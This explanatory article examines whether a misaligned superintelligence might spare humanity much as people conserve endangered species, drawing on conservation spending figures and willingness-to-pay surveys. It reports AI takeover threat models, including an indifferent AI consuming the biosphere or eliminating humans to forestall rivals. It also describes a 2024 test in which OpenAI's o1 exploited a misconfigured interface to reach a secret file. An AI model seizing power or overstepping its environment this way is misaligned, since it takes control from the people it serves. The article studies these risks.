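# Species conservation as an analogy for a superintelligence preserving humanity at small cost

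## The analogy and the argument built on it

The species conservation analogy compares how humans treat endangered animals with how a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might treat humans. Mountain gorillas and giant pandas cannot stop people from wiping them out, yet people spend a very small part of their wealth to keep them alive. Several writers on the risks of AI infer that an AI with overwhelming power might likewise keep humanity alive out of a mild preference, using resources it would barely miss. Others think the inference fails, mostly because they do not expect such an AI to have even that mild preference.

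The entrepreneur Elon Musk made the comparison on television in April 2023, when he announced plans for an AI devoted to understanding the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of the universe, as Fox News reported in *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which humanity could decide to hunt down and kill. "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats," he said, as quoted by ZME Science and Man of Many. Musk had earlier drawn a darker lesson from primates. He told Axios, in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them into a very small habitat. He named zoos and cage-like remnants of jungle as one possible outcome for people. Both remarks fit the chimpanzee's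 situation, since humans have taken most of its forest and now protect part of what is left.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. TweakTown quotes a nearly identical definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ seriously from what its developers intended. This can happen by accident, because developers train a modern AI on examples and rewards rather than writing out its goals line by line. The resulting goals may not be the ones they had in mind.

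In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over the future of Earth and what is launched from it. His definition excludes power that AIs acquire by compensating humans for it, provided the AIs keep their side of the bargain.

The conservation analogy applies after an AI takeover. If an AI did what its developers intended, or if humans still held power, human survival would not depend on the AI's mild preferences. After a takeover it might, much as the survival of gorillas depends on the preferences of humans.

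### Using, displacing and conserving animals

Humans keep some animals because they are useful, displace others without wishing them harm, and make a special effort to protect a few. An argument from "how we treat animals" can reach almost any conclusion if it switches between these three relationships.

Cattle are the clearest example of a species that people keep because it is useful. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says cattle survive because people have not yet learned to turn the matter in a cow into something they value more than the cow. He adds that the cattle population might collapse if laboratories succeed in growing meat.

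That has already happened to the horse, which is Soares's main example. He links the collapse in horse numbers to the automobile, but Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* attributes the American decline to cars and tractors together. It puts the peak at more than 25 million horses, ponies and mules in 1920, twelve years after the Ford Model T went on sale. The first tractors were heavy and crude, and farmers used them mainly for hard jobs such as plowing and threshing. General-purpose models in the 1920s and rubber tires in the 1930s extended them to more of the farm's work (Southeast AgNet, 2026). By 1954 American farms held roughly 4.1 million horses and mules, a fall of more than four-fifths. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, J. J. Csorba, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, wrote of an "almost complete replacement" by mechanical power.

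Feeding horses and mules also took up cropland, about 93 million acres at the peak in 1915, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor's effect on American agriculture. Once tractors replaced the animals, farmers could use that land for other purposes.

Horses did not die out. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) counted 6.65 million in the United States, but this figure covers all horses, so it does not continue the farm series. An older study publicized by US Equestrian found 9.2 million, about seven in ten of them used for recreation or showing. Soares thinks the remaining horses exist because some humans care about horses and enjoy having them around. This is broadly right, but racehorses and riding horses still provide a service, and the American Horse Council credits the whole industry with adding $177 billion to the economy. The gorilla is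 a clearer example of conservation, because most of the people who pay to protect it will never get a service from it.

The horse example is also relevant to a different hope, that humans could support themselves by working for a superintelligence. This hope rests on comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labor and the less productive one needs 50. If they trade, with the first making more of the buns and the second making only hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours.

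The sums are correct, but they assume that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a party's labor is worth more than the resources it lives on. A horse could pull a plow as well in 1950 as in 1900, but on most farms its work was no longer worth the cost of its hay. An AI that could build a better worker from the same matter and energy would have the same reason to replace humans that farmers had to replace horses with tractors.

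Vladimir Nesov, who writes on AI risk, points out in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them. A mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from people, so it would not have this motive for treating them badly.

An agent can displace a species without using it or being hostile to it. A developer might drain a marsh because the land is worth more to him dry, without considering the frogs at all.

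### An AI with no concern at all

Soares expects that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would treat them as the developer treats the frogs. He starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. Living things contain energy, which an AI could burn to get its other projects moving sooner. He estimated from memory, warning that he had not checked the figure for years, that a square meter of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a day's sunlight brings to the same area. Speed matters, he argues, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts earlier can reach more of them.

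Soares argues that Earth would not be spared just because it is tiny beside the rest of the solar system and an AI could mine asteroids instead. The AI could take the asteroids, the Sun's output and the biosphere, so long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect. Taking the Sun's output would be enough to kill everyone, since a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors that captures most of the Sun's light) would leave Earth to freeze. Soares adds that a humanity that has built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks removing humans would probably be easier for the AI than guarding against them forever.

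Not everyone finds these mechanisms equally convincing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has debated the matter with Soares at length, thinks guarding against humans would take a powerful AI almost no resources. He also finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industry would wreck the climate long before anything blocked out the Sun. Greenblatt likewise puts industrial expansion first, and says it could boil the oceans and dismantle the biosphere. Both agree with Soares about the outcome if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to spare them. Greenblatt expects that every human would die in that case.

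This argument assumes an AI that wants a lot of resources. One that was content with a few solar panels would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky doubts that development would stop there, because a company whose AI took a solar panel and left would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training on hard problems rewards tenacity. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the target and had it print the secret file. One such incident shows persistence at a task, which is quite different from wanting the Sun's energy. Greenblatt gives a stronger reason. If several AIs share power, rapid expansion requires only that some of them want it, unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

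Even if sparing Earth would take few of a superintelligence's resources, that does not help if it does not want to use them that way. Yudkowsky compares asking it to leave a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but will not send it. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend the money on anything he wanted, but says that almost everything depends on the condition "if he wanted to".

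### Six premises

The argument from conservation tries to supply the missing want. Set out in full, it has six premises:

1. Humans spend a small share of their resources on keeping weaker species alive.
2. Preserving humanity would cost a superintelligence a tiny share of its resources.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have slight concern for humans: a preference for their survival or wishes that is strong enough to justify trivial costs but not large sacrifices.
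4. Slight concern would be enough to make it pay.
5. What it preserved would be what people mean by humanity surviving.
6. The protection would last.

If premises 2 to 6 are true, humanity survives regardless of what humans do about gorillas. The argument uses the conservation record as evidence because humans are the one available case of a highly intelligent species with power over weaker ones, and they have some concern for those species and act on it. Their failures can also be made to fit the argument. Nesov observes that the species now under pressure are those that are costly to preserve, whether because people are unaware of the harm, cannot coordinate, or would have to put up with damage from the animals. If cost is what stops people, a much richer agent with the same mild preference should do better.

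The last five premises must all hold, so the argument is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to be true. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 59 percent chance. The argument also addresses only deaths caused by an AI's indifference. An AI might kill people to help it seize power, or because it wanted them dead or changed, and Greenblatt thinks very small amounts of concern are unlikely to help much in those cases. An AI could also spare people for reasons other than concern, such as trade or the expected reactions of other powerful beings, including aliens willing to offer something in return for human survival.

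The main participants disagree about the premises. Christiano defends the first five, especially the third, arguing that minds with messy preferences will often include a little kindness toward weak agents. Greenblatt argues that preserving humanity would take very little of an AI's resources, that AIs are likely to care slightly about humans, and that this slight concern would be enough unless the AI is impatient, competing or careless. Nesov defends those three premises and the sixth, because he expects that AIs able to keep their values from drifting will retain a slight regard for humanity indefinitely. Soares rejects the third and fifth premises and doubts the first in the sense Christiano needs, though he concedes that a trillionth of an AI's resources, used in exactly the right way, could well give living people an enjoyable future. Yudkowsky rejects the third premise and thinks the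 second offers no protection without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the conservation comparison in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the human wish to preserve nature a contingent quirk that an AI is unlikely to share. If an AI did share it, they expect the wish would be mixed with the AI's other preferences, as it is in people. They imagine a new breed of humans with music or loneliness edited out. TweakTown reports that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson made a cruder version of the point in conversation with Musk, suggesting that the machines would keep the docile humans.

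## What humans spend on endangered species and what it achieves

The analogy's first premise is that humans spend a small share of their resources on keeping weaker species alive. Christiano thinks humans would collectively give "much more than 1/millionth" of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. If so, he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would give a million times less than humans would.

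Governments and conservation bodies publish enough spending figures to test the claim, but the result depends heavily on which spending one counts. The broadest total is $220 billion a year, while the money aimed at particular threatened species is probably closer to $1 billion.

### World spending on nature

The widest total comes from the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, which reports that governments, companies and donors put $220 billion into "nature-based solutions" in 2023. The term covers work to protect, restore or sustainably use ecosystems in ways that benefit people as well as wildlife.

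Governments supplied $197 billion of this, nearly all of it at home. Their largest domestic item was biodiversity and landscape protection, at $82.2 billion. Sustainable farming, forestry and fishing received $66.3 billion, wastewater treatment and pollution control about $15 billion each, and environmental policy and other purposes $11.6 billion. UNEP estimates these figures by multiplying each broad category in national budgets by a fixed fraction, which is the same for every country.

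UNEP estimates that total spending must reach $571 billion a year by 2030 for countries to meet their targets on biodiversity, climate and land degradation, which leaves a gap of $351 billion. *Financing Nature* (2020), a much-quoted report by Andrew Deutz and colleagues, estimated a wider gap, with spending of $124 billion to $143 billion in 2019 and a need of $722 billion to $967 billion. The reports count different activities and use different targets, so the smaller gap in UNEP's newer report is not evidence that funding is catching up with need.

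### The price of helping threatened species

None of these totals isolates the money meant to keep particular species from dying out. In *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, McCarthy, Donald and colleagues (2012) tried to estimate what that would cost. They began with birds, the class of organisms that biologists know best, and used the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species by extinction risk. Species graded Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered count as threatened. The team estimated the cost of a modest goal, moving each threatened bird species at least one grade toward safety within ten years.

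The team asked experts on 211 species, 19 percent of all threatened birds, what conservationists had recently spent on each one and what the necessary work would cost. They then fitted a statistical model to the answers, predicting the cost from the size of a bird's breeding range, its dependence on forest, and the economic output per square kilometer and price levels of the countries where it breeds. They used this model to estimate the cost for the remaining threatened birds. The median was $848,000 a year per species, with a range of about $39,000 to almost $9 million.

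Between 1988 and 2008, conservation work moved 25 threatened bird species to a lower-risk category, at a median cost of $219,000 a year per species, about a quarter of the modeled figure. The paper suggests that conservationists may have taken the easier cases first. Islands may also explain part of the difference, because 76 percent of the successes lived on oceanic islands, compared with 35 percent of all threatened birds. A bird confined to an island usually has a small range, which costs less to protect.

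Helping 1,115 threatened bird species would cost $1.23 billion a year, or $875 million if costs are shared between species with overlapping ranges. A lot of sharing is plausible, since only a fifth of the money would go to measures such as captive breeding that help a single species. The most threatened species were the cheapest to help, again because their ranges tended to be small.

To extend the estimate to other living things, the team used data on 664 declining species in New Zealand, where conserving a bird species cost 4.2 times the median for other groups. Birds made up 7.65 percent of the threatened species on the Red List, so for every threatened bird there were about twelve other threatened species, each costing roughly a quarter as much. This gives $3.41 billion to $4.76 billion a year for all known threatened species. This extension is the weakest step in the calculation, because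 it applies one island country's cost ratio to the whole world. The Red List also now contains more than twice as many threatened species as it did in 2012, largely because biologists have assessed many more species, so the total would be higher today.

The median bird species in the sample received 12 percent of the funding the experts thought it needed, and only seven of the 211 species received more than 90 percent.

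Protecting land costs far more than these species programs. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that safeguarding 11,731 sites of importance for birds would take $65.1 billion a year, including $50.7 billion to buy the land or compensate its users. Adding sites for other groups of species raised the total to $76.1 billion. They noted that protecting both the species and the sites would still cost less than a fifth of what consumers spend on soft drinks.

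### American spending under the Endangered Species Act

The United States keeps unusually detailed accounts because the Endangered Species Act requires an annual report to Congress on spending for each protected species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures Fiscal Year 2022* (2026) gives a total of $834.8 million for the year to September 2022. Federal agencies reported $801.4 million and the states $33.3 million.

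The true sum is probably higher, because agencies report only the spending they can reasonably tie to the conservation of listed species. They do not have to divide up general salaries and running costs, and they leave out litigation. Only 26 state agencies identified any spending on individual species, and the Service does not verify the figures it receives.

The Associated Press published a larger figure in *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species* (Brown and Flesher, 2024), which found that almost half the money went to two kinds of fish. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service warns that its totals do not reveal real increases or decreases, because the number of agencies reporting and the way they calculate their spending change from year to year. The lower figure for 2022 is therefore not evidence of a cut.

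Some of the money comes from agencies whose main work is not conservation. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* lists the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which build and run dams, among the agencies that pay for work on listed species in the lands and waters they manage. They do this under the Endangered Species Act, which Congress passed in 1973. An engineer who pays for a fish ladder may not care about salmon, though the legislators who passed the law and the voters who have kept it presumably cared to some degree.

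American output in 2022 was about $26 trillion. The reported spending is therefore about 32 millionths of it, or $2.50 for each resident.

### Testing the one-millionth claim

UNEP equates its target of $571 billion with 0.5 percent of world output, which implies a world output of about $114 trillion. The percentage is rounded, so the true output could be a tenth higher or lower, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. One millionth of $114 trillion is $114 million.

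The table divides each kind of spending by that output. The two rows based on McCarthy and colleagues add 37 percent for American inflation between 2012 and 2024. The row for all threatened species is also based on the assumption that other species receive the same share of the funding they need as birds do, 12 percent.

| Spending | Source | Dollars a year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
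| All nature-based solutions | UNEP | 220 billion | 1,930 |
| Public spending on biodiversity and landscape protection | UNEP | 82.2 billion | 720 |
| Species listed under the US Act, American agencies only | U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service | 835 million | 7.3 |
| All known threatened species, at the funding rate for birds | McCarthy and colleagues | 560–780 million | 5–7 |
| Threatened birds only | McCarthy and colleagues | 145–205 million | 1.3–1.8 |

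The American agencies appear to spend more than the estimate for the entire world. The world estimate relies on a median, 12 percent, which doesn't reflect the few species that receive a great deal, such as the bird in the sample that received $15.2 million a year. American law also protects subspecies and local populations, including separate stocks of Pacific salmon, whose species as a whole may be in no danger. With other countries added to the American figure, about $1 billion, or nine millionths, is a reasonable guess for world spending aimed at particular species.

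The figure of 1,930 millionths is much too high as a measure of concern for other species, because it includes spending on nature-based solutions, which the UN defines as having to serve human well-being. A city that restores a wetland to filter its drinking water does so for its residents, though wildlife also benefits. Similarly, farmers want fertile soil, and fishing fleets want fish to catch next year. The largest item of private spending is $7.1 billion for biodiversity offsets, which developers mostly buy because the law makes them compensate for habitat they destroy.

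Even the narrower $82.2 billion for biodiversity and landscapes pays for much that people use, such as parks that attract tourists and forests that hold back floods. Some of the spending does reflect a wish for wild animals to go on existing, but budgets don't list spending by motive. Economists have tried to measure this wish with surveys that ask people how much they would pay.

Gifts are better evidence of motive, because donors rarely get anything back. UNEP traces about $271 million of private philanthropy to nature-based solutions in 2023, which is 2.4 millionths of world output and 60 percent below the 2021 peak of $692 million. UNEP leaves out what environmental charities spend, partly because it lacks reliable data on where their money comes from.

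These figures support Christiano's claim. The narrow guess of nine millionths, which counts only species programs, is well above one millionth, though whether it is "much more" is a matter of judgment. Some part of the $82.2 billion biodiversity and landscape budget must be added to it. If just over a tenth of that budget were spent for the animals' own sake, the total share would reach a hundred millionths.

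Conservation spending shows that humans pay something for creatures that have no power over them, but it doesn't exactly measure kindness in Christiano's sense. He means that existing weak agents get what they want, and a program can save a species without giving any individual animal what it wants. His category also extends beyond endangered species, and would include a shelter for stray dogs and perhaps aid to poor people abroad.

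Soares accepts that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to grow into something wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He thinks humans mix their regard for weaker creatures with their own ideas of how those creatures should develop, so he doubts that humans give even a millionth in Christiano's sense. Spending totals can't settle this because they don't show which of the two options people would have chosen.

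The shares are also averages over billions of people. A small group of enthusiasts could account for all of the nine millionths, and a randomly chosen person might well give nothing. Christiano accepts this because he counts variation between people as well as within each person, so the figure describes humanity as a whole.

### Results of the spending

In October 2025 the Red List covered 172,620 species, and the IUCN graded 48,646 of them, or 28 percent, as threatened. This percentage can't be applied to all species, because biologists have assessed only a small part of named species and did not choose them at random.

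Conservation can be working even when many species are threatened, because the number of threatened species doesn't show how many would have died out without help. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated this in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021) by asking experts how likely each of the species that had come closest to extinction would have been to disappear if nobody had acted. They concluded that conservation prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions from 1993 to 2020.

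Over the same period, ten bird and five mammal species died out or probably did. Without conservation, the total would have been between 43 and 63, about three to four times as high. This estimate relies on experts' judgment of what would have happened without conservation, and some of them had worked to save the species in question, which could have led them to overestimate its effect. Even at the low end of the estimate, conservation saved almost twice as many bird and mammal species as were lost. Many of the saved species are still in great danger of extinction.

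Experiments and field comparisons give a broader check that depends less on such judgments. *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), by Penny Langhammer and colleagues, combined 186 studies containing 665 trials. Each trial compared outcomes under a conservation measure with actual or estimated outcomes without it. The measure improved the state of nature or slowed its decline in two-thirds of the trials, and made no difference or did harm in the rest. Published trials may overstate how often conservation works, because projects with the money and skill to measure their results are likely to be better run than most.

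The record is much worse for the number of animals than for the number of species. The conservation organization WWF found that the vertebrate populations researchers monitor have shrunk by an average of 73 percent since 1970. UNEP reports this as the loss of 73 percent of wildlife populations, but a population can shrink by that much and still exist. People have become fairly good at preventing bird and mammal extinctions once they decide to try, but they have let most wild populations shrink.

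### Spending that harms animals

Some critics reply to Christiano that humans devote far more resources to goals that conflict with what animals want, such as eating meat, cheese and eggs, than to helping animals. If an AI were similar, kindness that made up a millionth of its motivation would not be reassuring, because its other goals would outweigh it.

The best-known figures seem to support them. UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion went into activities that directly damage nature in 2023, more than thirty times what went into nature-based solutions. Of this, $4.9 trillion was private loans, bonds and shares, and $2.4 trillion was government subsidies, including $1.13 trillion for fossil fuels, about $400 billion each for agriculture and water, and $60 billion for fisheries. The subsidies were 18 percent lower than in 2022, when governments were shielding households and companies from the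 energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The ratio of thirty to one is a poor measure of how humans weigh animals against other things. UNEP estimates the private share of harmful finance by rating industries on the pressure they put on nature. If an activity rates high or very high, UNEP counts all finance for it as harmful, whatever a particular company does to limit the damage. These activities include renewable energy and health care equipment. A loan to build a wind farm counts in full as harmful, although its purpose is to produce electricity and the harm to birds that fly into the blades is an unintended side effect.

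Subsidies for farming and fishing are a fairer comparison, because farms and fishing fleets are among the main ways people displace and kill animals. These subsidies total $470 billion, nearly six times the $82.2 billion that governments spend on biodiversity and landscapes. Governments pay them to support food production and rural incomes, and hardly any of the money is intended to make animals suffer or disappear.

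The critics are right that a little concern does not protect a creature whose interests conflict with something people want much more. People kill cows for beef even in a country that pays to protect its salmon. If keeping humans alive seriously obstructed what an AI wanted, the way humans treat animals would give us no reason to expect the AI to spare us. But the critics are wrong if they take the ratio to show that humans have no concern for animals. A person who eats beef every day can still sincerely give a little to save gorillas.

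Christiano's argument concerns cases where mercy takes almost no resources, so the useful evidence is how much humans pay before they stop. At today's prices, the program McCarthy and colleagues costed for all known threatened species would take $4.7 billion to $6.5 billion a year, or about 41 to 57 millionths of world output. Humans have paid something like a fifth of that, judging by the guess of $1 billion, and have spread it very unevenly. The ignorance and poor coordination that Nesov points to probably explain part of the shortfall. Some species have died out even though saving them would have cost almost nothing. An AI whose concern for humanity was about as strong as human concern for other species would therefore reliably protect humanity only if doing so took far less than a few dozen millionths of its resources, and perhaps not always then.

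## Why people value species they will never see

Economists use the term "existence value" for the value people place on something existing, apart from any use they will make of it. The wish for wild animals to go on existing is an example, though conservation budgets don't separate it from other motives. When economists try to measure existence value with surveys, the amount people say they would pay often depends surprisingly little on how many animals the money would save.

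### Krutilla's "Conservation Reconsidered"

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, brought the idea into economics in 1967 with his article "Conservation Reconsidered". Conservation economists had mostly studied how to make natural resources last. Krutilla suspected that technology was making this concern outdated, because industry kept finding substitutes for scarce materials. But nobody could manufacture a substitute for an unspoiled canyon. He wrote that the continued existence of such places is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals" (quoted in Banzhaf 2017).

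Krutilla meant "real income" in the ordinary economic sense. If a woman would pay $20 to keep a river undammed, the wild river is worth $20 to her, just as a shirt would be if she would pay $20 for it. A dam would leave her $20 worse off even if she never went near the river. Krutilla observed that some people are glad that wilderness remains in North America, although they would be appalled to find themselves in it.

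In a shorter article for the institute's magazine, Krutilla (1967) also warned that industrial society had already made many irreversible changes to American landscapes, plants and animals. Nobody can replace an extinct species the way a company can replace a factory it demolished too early.

According to *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), an anniversary essay in that magazine, most economists remember the article for sorting out the reasons people value nature. In the case of mountain gorillas, the main ones are:

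- **Use value:** a tourist pays to watch the gorillas, and a guide earns a living by leading her to them.
- **Option value:** a man has no plans to see them but would pay to keep the possibility open.
- **Bequest value:** a grandmother wants her descendants to inherit a world with gorillas in it.
- **Existence value:** a donor simply wants gorillas to exist, whether or not anyone ever sees them.

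One person can have all four motives and may not be able to say how much each contributes. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey in which Kevin Boyle and Richard Bishop tried to separate the motives. Half the respondents said what preventing the extinction of bald eagles in Wisconsin was worth to them. The other half answered the same question assuming that the eagles lived only in remote areas where nobody could view them. The second group offered less, as one would expect if some of the value came from seeing eagles, but still more than nothing.

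### How surveys put a price on existence

Economists can often infer use value from behavior, for example from what tourists spend to reach a park. Existence value affects behavior in few ways that economists can observe. Gifts to conservation charities are some evidence of it, but many people who would be sorry to lose a species give nothing, perhaps because they expect others to pay.

Contingent valuation is a survey method meant to get around this problem. The researcher describes an animal or place, a threat to it and a program that would reduce the threat. She explains how respondents would pay, perhaps through a tax or higher prices, and asks for the most they would give up to obtain the result, which is called their willingness to pay. For a loss, she could instead ask how much compensation they would accept. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of the method's controversies, explains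 that the right question depends on who has the right to the thing at stake. If people already have a right to clean water, for example, the researcher should not ask what they would pay for it.

An open-ended question lets respondents name any amount. A yes-or-no question asks each person whether they would pay one randomly chosen price, and the researcher works out average willingness to pay from the share who agree at each price. If 60 percent would pay $10 and 40 percent would pay $50, the average is at least $22, because 40 percent would pay at least $50 each and another 20 percent would pay at least $10.

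Some evidence suggests that the answers are meaningful. John Loomis sent the same people the same questionnaire about preserving Mono Lake in California twice, nine months apart. The two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But people tend to exaggerate how much they would pay. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments were typically 35 percent higher than real ones.

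### Estimates for threatened species

Economists have combined many of these surveys on threatened species in meta-analyses to look for patterns across studies. Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, updated a 1996 analysis and found that newer studies generally produced higher figures. Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues (2019), in *The worth of wildlife*, analyzed 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries. The average estimate was $414 per household in 2016 dollars, counting any future payments at their present value.

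Respondents would pay significantly more for species in greater danger and for charismatic species, the appealing animals that also dominate fundraising. The amount did not differ significantly between surveys with and without color photographs of the animal, or between developed and developing countries.

The individual estimates vary a lot, and some of the surveys were poor. Pannell (2019), who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, complained that many surveys asked vaguely about "protecting" a species without saying what threatened it or how safe the program would make it, and his team had to discard a lot of them. When the team tested its model on surveys it had not used to build it, the predictions were wrong by 48 percent on average. Richardson and Loomis had an average error of 34 to 45 percent even for the surveys in their own sample.

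The average of $414 is hard to reconcile with what people pay to protect species. At an interest rate of 3 percent, it equals about $12 a year forever, for one species. In 2022, reported federal and state spending on all the species protected under the Endangered Species Act came to about half that per American household. The act protects more than 1,600 species in the United States, so a household that valued each of them at $12 a year would be willing to pay nearly $20,000 a year to keep them all.

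Hardly anyone would agree to that. The gap arises partly because people exaggerate and partly because researchers tend to ask about animals people have heard of. A household also has less left to spend after each payment, so it could reasonably offer less for the thousandth species than for the first. But the size of the gap suggests that people asked about a single species are also expressing concern for wildlife in general. If so, asking them about a different species, or about ten, could produce much the same figure.

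### The bird study

The best-known test of this suspicion followed the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. That year an American court ruled that governments could claim damages for lost nonuse value, which includes existence value, wherever they could measure it reliably. Exxon therefore had a large financial interest in whether contingent valuation worked, and it hired William Desvousges and his colleagues at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test the method.

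Boyle, who was on the team, says Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the research. Desvousges recalls the team was responding to a list of research ideas from Exxon. He also says he expected contingent valuation to pass the test easily.

Oil companies in the southwestern United States kept waste oil in open ponds, where migrating waterfowl landed and died. The birds followed the Central Flyway, one of four main migration routes across the country. Respondents to the questionnaire read about a proposed federal regulation that would make the companies cover the ponds with heavy wire netting. The companies would pass on the cost through higher prices for petroleum products, which would raise most other prices too. After a reminder to consider their income and expenses, respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay each year for the covers.

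In an early version of the survey, this question got mixed up with another. Several people who tested it said they were worried about children falling into the ponds, so the researchers added that the ponds were in remote, sparsely populated areas.

In May and June 1991, 1,205 adults filled in the final version at two shopping malls in the Atlanta area. The team chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, so few respondents would ever hunt or watch these birds. Each person received one of three questionnaires at random. The questionnaires differed only in whether the covers would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and respondents didn't know there were other versions.

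| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, as described to respondents | Answers counted | Median | Mean | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $25 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $25 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

The payment per bird was about 90 times higher in the group asked about 2,000 birds than in the group asked about 200,000. If a household's payment is proportional to some power of the number of birds, the means for the smallest and largest groups give a power of about 0.02. A power of 1 would mean a constant price per bird, and a power of 0 would mean the same payment for any number of birds. At 0.02, doubling the number of birds would raise the payment by just over 1 percent.

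Answers varied widely, from nothing to $1,550, so the means are imprecise. By a rough calculation from this variation, the true mean for the 200,000-bird group could be anywhere from $21 lower to $37 higher than for the 2,000-bird group. Even at the upper end, a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average payment by less than half.

Desvousges and colleagues also compared the groups after adjusting for age, hunting experience and attitudes. Their better-fitting model gave averages of $57, $58 and $70, and the differences were not statistically significant. A model based on logarithms gave $76, $74 and $117, with weak evidence that people would pay more to save 200,000 birds than to save either smaller number.

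The team left out 29 percent of the answers. Most were from people who gave no figure, or who wrote zero because they objected to something about the question, such as having to pay for the companies' ponds. The rest were extreme amounts. Twenty-nine percent is a large share to leave out, but the team reports that other ways of cleaning the data did not substantially change the results.

A companion experiment avoided the problem of large numbers. Some people considered local response centers that would prevent 90 percent of the environmental damage from oil spills under 50,000 gallons. Others considered the same centers plus regional ones that would prevent 75 percent of the damage from larger spills. The second group was not willing to pay more than the first, whether the questions were open-ended or yes-or-no.

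The two kinds of question produced very different amounts. When the researchers asked people whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34 percent said yes, but only 3 percent of those who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more. People who agree to a proposed figure may be showing support for the program without thinking much about the cost.

### Explanations for ignoring the number

Psychologists and economists call this pattern scope insensitivity, which means valuing a benefit almost the same whether it is small or many times larger. Limited money can explain why a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds doesn't offer $8,000 to save 200,000, but not why it would pay as much as $80 for 2,000. A household that thinks 200,000 birds are worth $88 could easily offer 88 cents for 2,000, but people asked about 2,000 offered $80 on average.

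The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that when people are asked what they would pay to save birds from oil, they picture an exhausted bird with soaked feathers and translate their feelings about it into dollars. He proposed that they offer similar amounts to save 2,000 birds or 200,000 because the picture is much the same. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people one-sentence descriptions of environmental and public health problems, each with a proposed remedy. Some people said how much they would contribute to the remedy, while others rated how much they supported it or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems ranked in much the same order whichever question people answered, which suggests that a dollar figure is largely another way of expressing an attitude.

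Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people who say they would pay for a public good are buying moral satisfaction. They asked one group what they would pay to improve disaster preparedness and another what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and personnel. The two groups offered about the same amount. This would make sense if respondents were paying for the good feeling of contributing, because helping with part of a cause can feel as good as helping with all of it. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994) gives this some support. It found that a psychological model of altruism predicted what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. People may think of a voluntary payment as a gift but of a tax as a purchase or a duty.

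Bishop (2018) rejects the theory of good feelings because people also undervalue a whole relative to its parts when they buy ordinary private goods, where moral satisfaction is an implausible motive. Experimenters have found the effect in real transactions as well as in surveys. So at least some of the insensitivity must come from how people judge value in general.

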